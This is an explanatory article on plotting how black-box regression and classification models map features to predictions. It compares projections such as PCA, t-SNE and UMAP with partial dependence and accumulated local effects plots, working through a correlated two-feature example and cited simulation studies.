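# Visualising how black-box regression and classification models map features to predictions

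## The response surface of a model and the ways to flatten it

Supervised machine learning fits a rule to past cases and applies it to new ones. Each case has features, which are its measured properties, and a target, which is the value to predict. For a house, the features might be floor area, number of bedrooms and district, and the target might be the sale price. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write a model as a function h(x) = y that maps a feature vector x, a list of d numbers, to a target y. The task is regression when y can take any value on a continuous scale, and classification when y is one of a fixed set of labels, such as "repaid" and "defaulted".

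Training produces a prediction function, and the graph of that function over all the features is the response surface. With one feature, the surface is a curve. With two, it is a surface above a plane, and its height at each point is the prediction. With ten, it lies in an eleven-dimensional space, and any picture of it on paper leaves most of it out.

Burkart and Huber separate black-box models, such as neural networks, from models that people can read directly, such as a decision tree three levels deep. This distinction matters less for plotting. The plots that Hurley compares in *Model exploration using conditional visualization* need only a predict function, so they work the same way for a linear regression and a neural network. For these plots, a black-box model is any trained model that an analyst studies only through its predictions for chosen inputs.

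### The choice of output

For a regression model, the plot shows the one number that the model returns for each case. A classifier can usually return a probability p for a class, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), or only the label of the most probable class. According to *Partial dependence plots*, a page in the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, a classifier's plot may show the class probability or the decision function, a raw score that in logistic regression equals the log-odds. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, recommended plotting a score for each class that is logarithmically related to the class probability.

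The shape of a classifier's plot depends on whether it shows log-odds or probabilities. On the log-odds scale, a step from 0 to 2 and a step from 4 to 6 have the same height. Converted to probabilities, the first step runs from 0.50 to 0.88, while the second runs from 0.982 to 0.998 and is hardly visible.

An interaction is the part of a prediction in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A classification model can have a clear interaction on the probability scale and none on the log-odds scale, or the reverse. Suppose that a feature always adds 2 to the log-odds, regardless of the other features. On the probability scale, its effect is large for cases near 0.5 and negligible for cases near 1, so it seems to depend on the other features. Averages also depend on the scale. Two cases with log-odds of 0 and 4 have a mean log-odds of 2, which corresponds to a probability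 of 0.88, but the mean of their two probabilities is 0.74.

Plotting predicted labels discards much more information than plotting probabilities. In a two-class problem, cases with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same colour, so the plot shows only where the boundary between the classes lies.

### A worked example

A function of two features is small enough to draw completely, which makes it a good test of pictures that show only part of a surface. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, used this one in their simulations:

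f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2

Both features follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. Heiß and colleagues also added noise to the target and included two dummy features, x3 and x4, which are independent of everything else and do not enter f. If f itself stands in for the trained model, there is no fitting error, so any difference between f and a plot of f comes from the plotting method.

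The mean prediction is 1.4. The term x1 contributes 0 to it, x2²/2 contributes 0.5, and x1·x2 contributes 0.9, the correlation between x1 and x2. The variance of the prediction is 5.11, because the three terms have variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.81, and the covariance between the last two adds 1.8. Because of the interaction term x1·x2, raising x1 by one unit changes the prediction by 1 + x2, which is 2 when x2 = 1, 0 when x2 = −1, and −1 when x2 = −2.

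The feature distribution, the joint distribution of the features in the data that the model is meant for, is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal x1 = x2. Among cases with x1 = 2, x2 has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The point (2, 2) is therefore unremarkable, whereas (2, −2) lies almost nine standard deviations below that mean. The data are about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as dense at (2, 2) as at (2, −2), so no realistic sample will contain a case near (2, −2).

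| Point (x1, x2) | Prediction f | Data nearby |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | Dense |
| (2, 2) | 8 | Some |
| (−2, −2) | 4 | Some |
| (2, −2) | 0 | Practically none |
| (−2, 2) | −4 | Practically none |

Evaluating a model at feature combinations that rarely occur in the data is extrapolation. Here the formula is known, so f(2, −2) = 0 is correct by definition. But if a model is fitted to a sample from this distribution, the sample contains no data near that point, and the model's prediction there depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

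Real data also have such corners. Hurley fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to counts of people on a Massachusetts trail over 90 days, with the day's high and low temperatures among the features. The hottest day had a high of 97°F and a low of 71°F. One kind of plot shows how the prediction for that day changes as the high varies from 40°F to 97°F, with the low still at 71°F. The high is therefore below the low over more than half of the curve. The forest returns a prediction for each of these impossible days, and the curve has no gap or kink to mark them.

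### Why nobody can draw the whole surface

Friedman observed that a graph of a function against its arguments is a comprehensive summary, but that such graphs are possible only for very few arguments. One numerical feature gives a curve, and two give a contour plot or a perspective drawing. If one of the two features is categorical, a row of panels can show the function, with one panel for each category. With more features, the number of points to evaluate quickly becomes unmanageable. At ten values per feature, a grid has 100 points for two features and 10¹⁰, or ten billion, for ten.

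Evaluating a model at ten values of each of ten features gives ten billion predictions, and the main difficulty is displaying them. Computing them takes less than three hours at a million predictions per second, although twenty features would take about three million years at the same speed. A heat map of two features shows only 100 of the predictions because it holds the other eight features fixed. Those eight features have a hundred million combinations of values, and each combination needs its own heat map.

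Most of these maps would also not be useful. A data set of 10,000 cases can occupy at most one in a million cells of the grid, so nearly everything in the complete set of maps would be extrapolation, or at best interpolation across wide gaps. Hurley notes the same problem in displays with one panel per combination of conditions, where most panels are empty as the number of conditions grows.

### Four reductions

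Every practical plot therefore discards something, and there are four main ways to do it.

A slice plots a model's predictions as one or two features vary and the rest are held at fixed values, called the section point. The idea comes from data graphics. The trellis display, which Becker, Cleveland and Shyu described in 1996, splits a data set into panels by the values of some variables and plots the others within each panel. Hurley shows how to overlay a model's predictions on such panels. A slice gives exact values of the response surface, but only for its own section point.

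Averaging removes the dependence on a section point. Friedman's partial dependence, published in 2001, sets one or two features to given values, leaves the others as they are in the data, and averages the predictions. According to Friedman, a collection of such plots can seldom describe a model comprehensively, but it often gives helpful clues, especially when interactions involve only a few features at a time.

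Slices and averages keep the original features as axes, so a reader can tell what a move along an axis means. The other two reductions, projection and inverse projection, give up those axes to let all features vary at once. A projection computes each case's position in the plane from its whole feature vector, and colour can then show the prediction. An inverse projection assigns a full feature vector to each location in the plane. Colouring every pixel by the class the model predicts for its feature vector produces a decision map, which Rodrigues and colleagues introduced in 2018.

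### Projecting the data: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear projection. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define it as finding the weighted sum of the features with the largest variance, then the one with the next largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The weights are the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Plotting the first two components gives the best flat approximation to the cloud of points, because it minimises the sum of squared distances between the points and their approximations. The share of total variance that the two components account for measures how good the approximation is. For nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, Jolliffe and Cadima report that this share exceeds 95 percent, with the first axis representing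 overall size and the second an aspect of shape. Often the share is far lower. The components also change if one feature is recorded in millimetres instead of metres, so analysts commonly divide each feature by its standard deviation beforehand.

PCA preserves spread in the features, which may be unrelated to the prediction. In the worked example, the variance is 1.9 along x1 + x2, 1 along each of the dummies x3 and x4, and 0.1 along x1 − x2. A two-dimensional PCA plot therefore uses its second axis for an arbitrary mixture of x3 and x4, which have no effect on f, and drops x1 − x2, even though f depends on it.

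t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on large distances in order to keep neighbours together. The method of van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, first turns the distances from each point into probabilities of choosing each other point as a neighbour. A bell curve around the point supplies these probabilities, and its width depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, typically between 5 and 50. Symmetrising them gives a similarity p for every pair. The algorithm then computes a similarity q for the same pair from the positions in the plane, and moves the points to minimise the sum of p·log(p/q). This cost is high when two near neighbours end up far apart and low when two distant points end up close together. In the plane, q falls off much more slowly with distance than a bell curve would. The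 slow decline deals with what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem: a plane has too little room for all the points at moderate distance from a given point in ten dimensions, so the method lets them sit further out than they really are.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), as described by McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), also works from neighbours. For each point, the algorithm takes the distances to its neighbours, subtracts the distance to the nearest one, and scales the rest by the size of the local neighbourhood, so that dense and sparse regions count alike. It combines these scaled distances into a single network whose links have strengths between 0 and 1, then arranges the points in the plane so that a network built from the arrangement matches the original as closely as possible. McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the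 global structure" than t-SNE.

Later measurements give that claim little support. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review whose many co-authors include McInnes, compared six methods on four data sets. It measured local quality as the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that remain its neighbours in the plot, and global quality as the correlation between distances in the plot and distances in the full space. t-SNE had the highest local quality. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all distances, had the highest global quality. In a set of 23,800 mouse brain cells, both t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen clear families of cells, but not how the families group into the three major classes, which PCA made obvious. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters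 look tighter.

In *DREAMS*, Kury (2025) judges that no established method yet does both jobs well, and proposes a blend of t-SNE and PCA with an adjustable balance between them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA, the simpler tool, much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

These differences affect what a reader can infer when a model's predictions colour the points. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, the distance between two clusters is not a reliable measure of how far apart they are in the feature space, as de Bodt and colleagues stress, and the plot can exaggerate gaps. In their plots of human genotypes, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A smooth change in a model's predictions could look like a jump for the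 same reason. PCA can instead hide gaps between groups. Its first two components carried only 5.8 percent of the variance in the genotype data, and groups that overlapped in the plot separated on the third component. Two colours that mix in a PCA plot may therefore belong to regions that the model separates cleanly.

### A set of points and a function defined everywhere

All three methods plot a finite number of cases, but a model is a function with a prediction for every possible feature vector. In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea distinguish projections, which visualise sets, from decision maps, which visualise functions. A scatterplot of 1,000 coloured points shows 1,000 predictions. The model is also defined in the blank space between the points, but the plot doesn't show what it would predict there.

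Filling in the blank areas of the plot is difficult because it requires matching each location to a feature vector. In their basic forms, t-SNE and UMAP compute positions for the given cases without learning a formula, so a new case has no obvious position and a blank location has no obvious feature vector. PCA has a formula, but it maps many feature vectors to each position. On the first principal component of the worked example, the points (0, 0) and (−2, 2) both land at zero, although f is 0 at one and −4 at the other. Any rule that maps the plane back to feature vectors has to choose one of the many that share a position, so the picture depends on the rule.

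In *Visualizing statistical models*, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann advise displaying the model in the data space, by drawing the response surface among the observations in the space of the original features. The reverse is more common, and they call it showing the data in the model space. A familiar example is a plot of residuals (the errors of the fit) against fitted values, which reduces each observation to two numbers that the model produced and omits the features. Such a plot can reveal that a model fits badly, but it is much less helpful for finding where in the feature space it does so, or what shape the surface has there.

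Wickham and colleagues sample many feature vectors, compute the model's prediction for each, and plot these artificial points together with the real data. They prefer a sampling scheme between a regular grid, which tends to produce distracting patterns, and purely random sampling, which needs many more points to look like a continuous surface. With more than three dimensions, they view the result through a grand tour, an animation that rotates smoothly through a sequence of two-dimensional projections.

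For a classifier, the method colours the sampled points by predicted class, or keeps only the points near a boundary. It finds these by the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which shrinks towards zero at a boundary. On data from 178 wines of three grape varieties, the method showed boundary shapes that an accuracy score would not reveal. A support vector machine (a classifier that can draw curved boundaries) using three of the features enclosed one class in a tight pocket almost entirely inside the region of another. With five features the views were harder to read, but they still showed a nearly flat boundary between two of the varieties and a curved one around the third.

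The advice doesn't specify how far the data space extends. Wickham and colleagues take it to be the region where reliable inference is possible. This is usually a box around the data, but perhaps only a small part of that box when the features depend strongly on one another. In the worked example, the ellipse that holds 95 percent of the cases fills about a third of the square that just encloses it, compared with 79 percent if x1 and x2 were uncorrelated. Sampling the square evenly therefore puts about two-thirds of the points outside the ellipse, and the finished plot doesn't show that the data support the predictions near (2, −2) less well than those near (2, 2).

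## Plotting the average effect of one or two features

Averaging over all features but one reduces a model's response surface to a curve, with the remaining feature on the horizontal axis. Analysts draw three such curves: partial dependence, the marginal plot and accumulated local effects. The three have the same shape if the features are independent, but if the features are correlated, one curve can rise where another falls, even though all three are calculated correctly from the same model.

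### Computing the three curves

Partial dependence (PD) averages over every case at every point of the curve. If rᵢ stands for all the features of case i except x1, the PD of x1 at a value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n cases in the data. The analyst chooses a grid of values for x1, writes the first value into the x1 column of every row, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions. Repeating this for each grid value gives the curve. With 50 grid values and 10,000 cases, the model has to make 500,000 predictions. Heiß and colleagues pass on a recommendation to place the grid values at quantiles of the feature instead of at equal distances, which makes the grid dense where the data are dense.

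The marginal plot averages predictions only over cases whose own x1 is close to v. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) estimate it by averaging f(v, rᵢ) over the cases in a chosen neighbourhood of v. With plenty of data and a narrow neighbourhood, the result approaches the expected prediction given x1 = v. A smooth line through a scatterplot of predictions against x1 shows nearly the same thing.

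Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu introduced, also draw on nearby cases only, but they average changes in the prediction instead of predictions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range of x1 into K intervals, usually at quantiles, so that each holds about n/K cases.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the prediction with x1 at the upper edge and again with x1 at the lower edge, leaving the other features alone, and take the difference.
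3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, which gives the height of the curve at each edge.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

For a smooth model, the sum approaches an integral as the intervals narrow. The integrand at each value z is the mean slope of f in the x1 direction among cases with x1 = z, and the integral runs up to v. The last step centres the curve, because the sum starts from an arbitrary height. Analysts often centre PD curves too, to make their shapes comparable.

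The function from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, gives different PD and ALE curves for the four cases (−1.5, −2), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 2). At x1 = −2, 0 and 2, the PD is −1, 1 and 3, so the curve rises by 2 on each side of zero. For ALE, we use two intervals, from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2. Moving x1 across the lower interval changes the prediction by −2 for the case with x2 = −2 and by 2 for the case with x2 = 0, which average 0. Across the upper interval, the changes are 2 and 6, which average 4. The ALE curve is therefore flat from −2 to 0 and rises by 4 from 0 to 2.

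ALE needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, whereas PD needs more as the number of grid values increases. According to Apley and Zhu, PD needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE when there are 50 grid values.

### Three curves for the worked example

With standard normal features, a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited data, each curve for x1 has an exact formula.

In the PD calculation, x2 keeps its overall mean of 0 and variance of 1 at every value of x1. The term x2²/2 therefore averages 0.5 and the term x1·x2 averages 0, so the PD is x1 + 0.5. The mean of the PD is 0.5, while the mean prediction is 1.4. The difference of 0.9 comes from the correlation between x1 and x2, which PD removes by setting x1 to the same value in every row. After centring, the PD is x1.

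For the marginal plot, x2 has a mean of 0.9·x1 and a variance of 0.19 among cases with a given x1, so x2²/2 averages 0.405·x1² + 0.095 and x1·x2 averages 0.9·x1². The curve is x1 + 1.305·x1² + 0.095, and its mean does equal the mean prediction of 1.4.

ALE averages the slope of f in the x1 direction, 1 + x2, over the cases at each value of x1, which gives 1 + 0.9·x1. Integrating this average and centring the result gives x1 + 0.45(x1² − 1).

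| x1 | PD, centred | ALE, centred | Marginal plot, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.00 | −0.65 | 1.92 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.35 | 5.92 |

All three have the form x1 + c·(x1² − 1), where c is 0 for PD, 0.45 for ALE and 1.305 for the marginal plot. Of the 1.305, 0.405 comes from x2²/2, only because cases with an extreme x1 tend to have an extreme x2 as well. The remaining 0.9 comes from the interaction x1·x2. ALE leaves out the 0.405 because x2 stays the same in each of its differences, so x2's own effect cancels. It keeps half of the 0.9 because x1·x2 grows along the diagonal where the data lie as both factors grow, and the ALE of x1 includes only the growth that comes from moving x1. The other half appears in the ALE of x2, which is 0.95(x2² − 1), compared with a PD of 0.5(x2² − 1).

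The PD and ALE disagree most at low values of x1. At x1 = −2, the PD has a slope of 1 and the ALE has a slope of −0.8. Both are correct, because a small increase in x1 raises the prediction by 1 per unit when averaged over the whole population, but lowers it for the cases that actually have x1 = −2, where x2 is about −1.8.

The choice of curve therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. The marginal plot shows the typical prediction for cases with a high x1, including the effects of other features typical of those cases. PD shows the average prediction if every case in the population had the same x1 and kept its other features. ALE shows how the model's predictions change with small changes in x1, using only cases for which those values of x1 are realistic.

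The marginal plot is a poor guide to how a model uses a feature. If a model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses, the marginal plot for the ignored feature still slopes, while its PD and ALE curves are flat. The same problem in regression is called omitted variable bias. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, PD and ALE curves each reproduce the function for their feature up to a constant, however strong the correlations are. Apley and Zhu call this property additive recovery.

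Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE or PD plot as a forecast of how the prediction for one case would change as x1 moves across its full range with everything else fixed. In the worked example, the ALE rises by 3.8 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. Over that range, the prediction rises by only 2 for a case with x2 = 0 and by 5.6 for a case with x2 = 1.8. The ALE curve adds up small changes in prediction from different cases, using those near x1 = 0 for the beginning of this range and those near x1 = 2 for the end.

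### Two features at once

PD works the same way for two features. The analyst sets two columns to the same pair of values in every row, averages the predictions, repeats this over a grid of pairs, and draws the averages as a contour plot or heat map. In the worked example, the two-feature PD of x1 and x2 is f itself, because the dummy features have no effect. The plot shows each feature's separate effect as well as their interaction, so a strong effect of one feature can hide a moderate interaction.

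Two-feature ALE isolates the interaction between x1 and x2. It divides the plane into K × K cells. For each case in a cell, it computes the change in the prediction as x1 crosses the cell with x2 held at the cell's upper edge, then subtracts the corresponding change with x2 held at the lower edge. In the worked example, the terms x1 and x2²/2 cancel in this double difference, which equals a·b for every case in a cell of width a and height b. ALE then averages the double differences within each cell, accumulates the averages in both directions, and removes any remaining one-feature effects.

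For the worked example the result is x1·x2 − 0.45(x1² + x2²), whereas PD, after subtraction of the one-feature curves, leaves x1·x2. The two ways of dividing up the surface are both complete, but they share out the prediction differently. At the point (2, 2), where f is 8:

| | Mean | x1 | x2 | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8 |
| ALE | 1.4 | 3.35 | 2.85 | 0.4 | 8 |

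The ALE interaction plot by itself is almost flat along the diagonal, where the data are. Its large values are in the corners without data, such as −7.6 at (2, −2).

Apley and Zhu illustrate such a plot with a neural network fitted to 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using 11 features for time and weather. The ALE interaction of hour and weather ranged from about −50 to +60 bicycles, nearly as wide a range as that of the one-feature effect of weather. Bad weather reduced predicted rentals most at rush hour. When Apley and Zhu added the one-feature curves to the interaction, predicted rentals fell with worsening weather at every hour, whereas the interaction plot on its own seemed to show rentals increasing around midnight as the weather got worse.

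Correlated features leave many cells without data, and ALE has to accumulate effects across them. The software that accompanies the method fills each empty cell with a weighted average from nearby occupied cells and can mark the empty ones with black rectangles. Apley and Zhu prove that the values filled in outside the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region that contains all the points) do not affect the plot inside the hull. This guarantee does not cover empty cells inside the hull. For two features, ALE is clearly faster to compute than PD because it needs four predictions per case instead of K². With K = 100 on the bicycle data, a two-feature PD plot took about eight minutes on a laptop and the ALE version took less than a second.

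### The extrapolation objection to partial dependence

Writing every grid value into every row creates combinations that the data do not contain. In the worked example, real cases with x1 = 2 typically have an x2 of 1.8, but PD at x1 = 2 averages over the full range of x2. About 83 percent of the rows it uses have an x2 more than two standard deviations from 1.8. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of a PD plot of job tenure that includes predictions for young workers with very long tenure.

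Apley and Zhu simulated 200 points close to the line x1 = x2, set the target to x1 + x2² without noise, and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. The PD curve was much too high at low values of x1, because it averaged in the tree's overestimates for the corner where x1 is low and x2 is high, which held no data. The ALE curves for both features stayed close to the truth, a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2. The marginal plots for the two features looked similar because each mixed both effects. Apley and Zhu then added noise and fitted neural networks to 50 new data sets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

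Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain how models go wrong in regions without data. They trained 100 random forests, each on 200 points whose features x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. The target was x1 plus a little noise, so x2 was irrelevant. In the region with data, the average forest depended only on x1, but in the empty corners its predictions also depended on x2. A tree with no cases in a corner predicts the average of cases from one of the two populated ends of the diagonal, and which end it uses depends on where its splits happen to fall. Neural networks failed differently. Networks trained on separate samples agreed near the data but diverged away from it.

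This problem occurs only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, a combination that Hooker and Mentch note is very common. They prove that for a linear regression fitted by least squares, the PD of a feature is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however the features are correlated.

In the bicycle rental data, the ALE curve for the "feels like" temperature rose up to about 26°C and then declined, while the PD curve for the same neural network kept rising beyond 40°C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense about cycling in the heat. That agreement is weaker evidence than their simulations, because nobody knows the true effect of temperature on these rentals. The example does show that the choice of plot can reverse the conclusion an analyst draws from a single model.

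### The case for partial dependence

One reply is that PD is meant to describe the model, and does so accurately. The predictions in the empty corners are real outputs, which anyone who submits such a case will receive. If someone is auditing a lending model that will be used on unusual applicants, the plot should not hide those outputs. This argument supports reading the curve as a fact about the model. It does not support using the curve to learn about bicycles or wages, because the predictions in the corners reflect the learning algorithm more than the world.

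PD also has a causal interpretation. Its formula is the same as the back-door adjustment in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which computes the average outcome if someone intervened to set x1 to v. PD equals this average if the other features account for every common cause of x1 and the target, none of them is an effect of x1, and the model correctly predicts the expected target at all the feature combinations that enter the average.

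In the worked example, suppose that f gives the true expected outcome and that x2 is a cause of x1. Setting x1 to 2 for everyone then leaves x2 unchanged, and the average outcome is the uncentred PD, 2.5. Suppose instead that x1 causes x2, with no common causes. Setting x1 to 2 then raises x2 to about 1.8, and the average outcome is 7.3, the height of the marginal plot. The data and the fitted model could be identical in both situations, so no plot can show which one holds. The causal reading also requires correct predictions in the regions where data are missing, so the extrapolation objection still applies.

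Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, defends PD because its target doesn't depend on the correlation between the features. Her test case is a linear model in which the interaction term x1·x2 has a coefficient of 0.1. The PD of x2 has a slope of 0.5 whether the correlation is −0.9, 0 or 0.9. For the same model, the ALE of x2 changes with the correlation. At −0.9 it is 2.3·x2 − 0.018·x2², which flattens as x2 increases, and at 0.9 it is −1.3·x2 + 0.018·x2², which steepens.

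Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that the sum of a model's PD curves is the best additive approximation to the model when the features are independent, but not when they are dependent.

### Objections to accumulated local effects

Grömping calls ALE plots defective because they attribute part of an interaction to the separate effects of the features. The term 0.45(x1² − 1) in the worked example illustrates this, since f contains no x1². Apley and Zhu had already found the same kind of term for the product x1·x2 with correlated normal features. They argue that it is unclear whether one-feature effects mean anything when features are dependent and interact strongly, and that the curved ALE plot of the product may even be more revealing than its flat PD plot. They also think the debate has largely no practical importance, because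 nobody should interpret one-feature curves alone when interactions are strong. Grömping replies that one could excuse the marginal plot by the same reasoning, although everyone rejects that plot for mixing in the effects of correlated features.

The comparison with the marginal plot goes too far, because a marginal plot can slope for a feature that the model never uses and an ALE plot can't. The ALE slope of −0.8 at x1 = −2 also correctly describes how the model behaves for the cases found there. Grömping's example does show that an ALE curve depends on both the model and the population. If the features in the worked example were uncorrelated, the ALE curve for x1 would be straight even with the same model, so the bend is not a property of the model alone.

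One of her own simulations also favours ALE. She fitted two random forests to 2,000 points from her linear model with a correlation of −0.9. The first forest considered one randomly drawn feature at each split, and the second considered both. Each explained 95.3 percent of the variance in the training data, but over a grid that included the empty corners, the mean squared error was 336 for the first and 133 for the second, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified regression. An analyst could not have detected these errors from the fit to the data. For the first forest, the PD of x2 was nearly flat, while the ALE recovered the upward slope in the middle of the range, where most of the data lay.

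Grömping still recommends PD, but with the individual curves it averages (ICE curves) and points marking the actual predictions, so that readers can see which parts of a curve have data. For strongly correlated features, she proposes a stratified PD plot, which groups the cases by the correlated feature and draws a separate PD curve for each group, covering only the range that occurs in that group. In an example with 392 car models grouped by horsepower, predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine displacement among the least powerful cars but hardly at all among the most powerful.

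Grömping, like Hooker and Mentch, rejects the seemingly simpler remedy of restricting the PD average to realistic rows, because averaging predictions over only the nearby cases turns the PD curve into a marginal plot.

ALE's intervals are a weakness that PD doesn't have. Wide intervals bring back some extrapolation. Suppose an analyst divides 1,000 cases from the worked example into ten intervals at the quantiles of x1. The top interval runs from about 1.3 to the largest value, around 3.2. A case at (1.3, 1.2) then contributes a prediction at (3.2, 1.2), where x2 is almost four standard deviations below its usual value for that x1. Accordingly, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, say that ALE reduces extrapolation by keeping evaluations close to real cases, but does not eliminate it. Narrow intervals hold few cases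 each, which makes the curve noisy.

A sum from left to right needs an order, and some features have no natural one. Apley and Zhu order the categories so that neighbouring ones have similar distributions of the other features, which keeps extrapolation low. The shape of the curve depends on the order chosen.

Practice has moved towards ALE for correlated data. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, advises PD for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, report that ALE plots are widely used and extend the idea to feature importance scores. *TWICE* presents both PD and ALE curves for its wage model, which is sensible because a marked difference between them indicates that correlation is affecting at least one of them, through extrapolation, an interaction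 or both.

### Four sources of error in an estimated curve

The formulas for the worked example assume a known function and unlimited data. In practice an analyst has a model fitted to one sample and draws the curve from a finite set of cases. Heiß and colleagues split the resulting error into four parts. They measure it against the true curve, meaning the PD or ALE of the function that generated the data:

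mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

| Part | Where it comes from | In PD | In ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bias | The learner makes the same error at every refit | Average error of the predictions | Accumulated average error of the local changes |
| Estimation bias | Curves from finite samples are off on average, even for a fixed model | None on held-out data | Empty intervals and the width of the intervals |
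| Model variance | New training data produce a different model | At most the average variance of the predictions | Limited by the variance of the local changes |
| Estimation variance | New cases for the average produce a different curve | Shrinks as 1/n | Shrinks roughly as K/n |

The estimation variance of a centred PD depends on interactions. If x1 doesn't interact with any other feature, every case gives the same curve apart from its height, so the choice of cases doesn't affect the centred PD. In the worked example, x1 interacts with x2, and the estimation variance of the centred PD at x1 = v is v²/n for n cases. Its average over the distribution of x1 is 0.0008 for 1,250 cases and 0.004 for 250.

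To measure the parts, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three functions. The first is the worked example. The second is a standard test function with a sine, a parabola and two linear terms on independent features. The third is a physics formula for the interference of two waves. They fitted two kinds of model to the data. The additive models were sums of splines, which are smooth piecewise curves, for single features and pairs of features. The other models came from XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Heiß and colleagues carefully tuned one version of each kind and deliberately made another overfit, meaning that it followed the noise in its training data. They used samples of 1,250 or 10,000 points and repeated each combination 30 times with new data.

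Their figures for the worked example support the extrapolation objection. With 1,250 points, the tuned XGBoost model had an error of 0.28 for the PD of x1 and 0.016 for its ALE, both computed on the training data. On validation data, the errors were 0.30 and 0.047, and nearly all of the PD error was squared bias. With 10,000 points, the validation errors were 0.18 for PD and 0.005 for ALE. Eight times as much data thus cut the ALE error by nearly 90 percent but the PD error by only 40 percent, as one would expect if the PD error comes mainly from corners that stay empty at any realistic sample size. The tuned additive model had a PD error of only 0.005 at 1,250 points. It is built from smooth functions of one and two features, which is close to the true form of f, so it can extrapolate where trees can't.

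### Which data to average over

An analyst who has split the data into training and validation sets has to decide which to use for the curve. Grömping points out that the plot need not use the training data, and that the data it uses should reflect the cases to which the model will be applied. If those cases differ greatly from the training data, the curve will again include predictions that the training data don't support.

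When all the data come from one population, the curve can be computed from either the training points or held-out points. An overfitted model behaves differently on the training points it has memorised, which could bias a curve computed from them. Held-out points avoid this, but there are fewer of them. Heiß and colleagues found that software, textbooks and practitioners disagree about which to use, and compared three options. The first was to fit the model on all the points and draw the curve from the same points. The second, validation, was to fit on 80 percent and draw the curve from the other 20 percent. The third, five-fold cross-validation, was to fit five models, each on four fifths of the data, draw a curve for each from the remaining fifth, and average the five curves.

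The bias feared from using training data was negligible, even for overfitted models, and sample size mattered much more. For the tuned additive model with 1,250 points, the ALE error for x1 was 0.0022 on training data, 0.0148 on the validation set and 0.0103 with cross-validation. The corresponding PD errors varied much less, at 0.0051, 0.0089 and 0.0053.

ALE suffers more because its intervals contain few cases. Heiß and colleagues used 100 grid points, so a validation set of 250 cases leaves about two and a half cases per interval. By chance, around eight intervals will be empty, whereas with 1,250 cases practically none will be. Squared bias made up somewhat less than half of the validation error of 0.0148, as one would expect from such gaps. Cross-validation helps less here than it does for PD, because each of its five curves also comes from only 250 cases, and averaging curves with the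 same bias doesn't remove it. The comparison is imperfect because the validation option also used a model trained on 1,000 points instead of 1,250.

Redrawing the curves while keeping each model fixed separates the variance due to the choice of cases from the variance due to the model. For one interacting feature of the sine function, the ALE curve of the tuned XGBoost model had a total variance of 0.094 on validation data. The choice of cases contributed about 0.074 of this, compared with 0.011 when the curve used the training data. For PD on validation data, the choice of cases contributed only 0.004.

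Cross-validation did best for overfitted models, whose curves change a lot from one training sample to the next. In the worked example, the variance of the PD of x2 for the overfitted XGBoost model was 0.226 on training data, 0.242 on validation data and 0.129 with cross-validation. For the ALE of x2, the variances were 0.101, 0.602 and 0.099.

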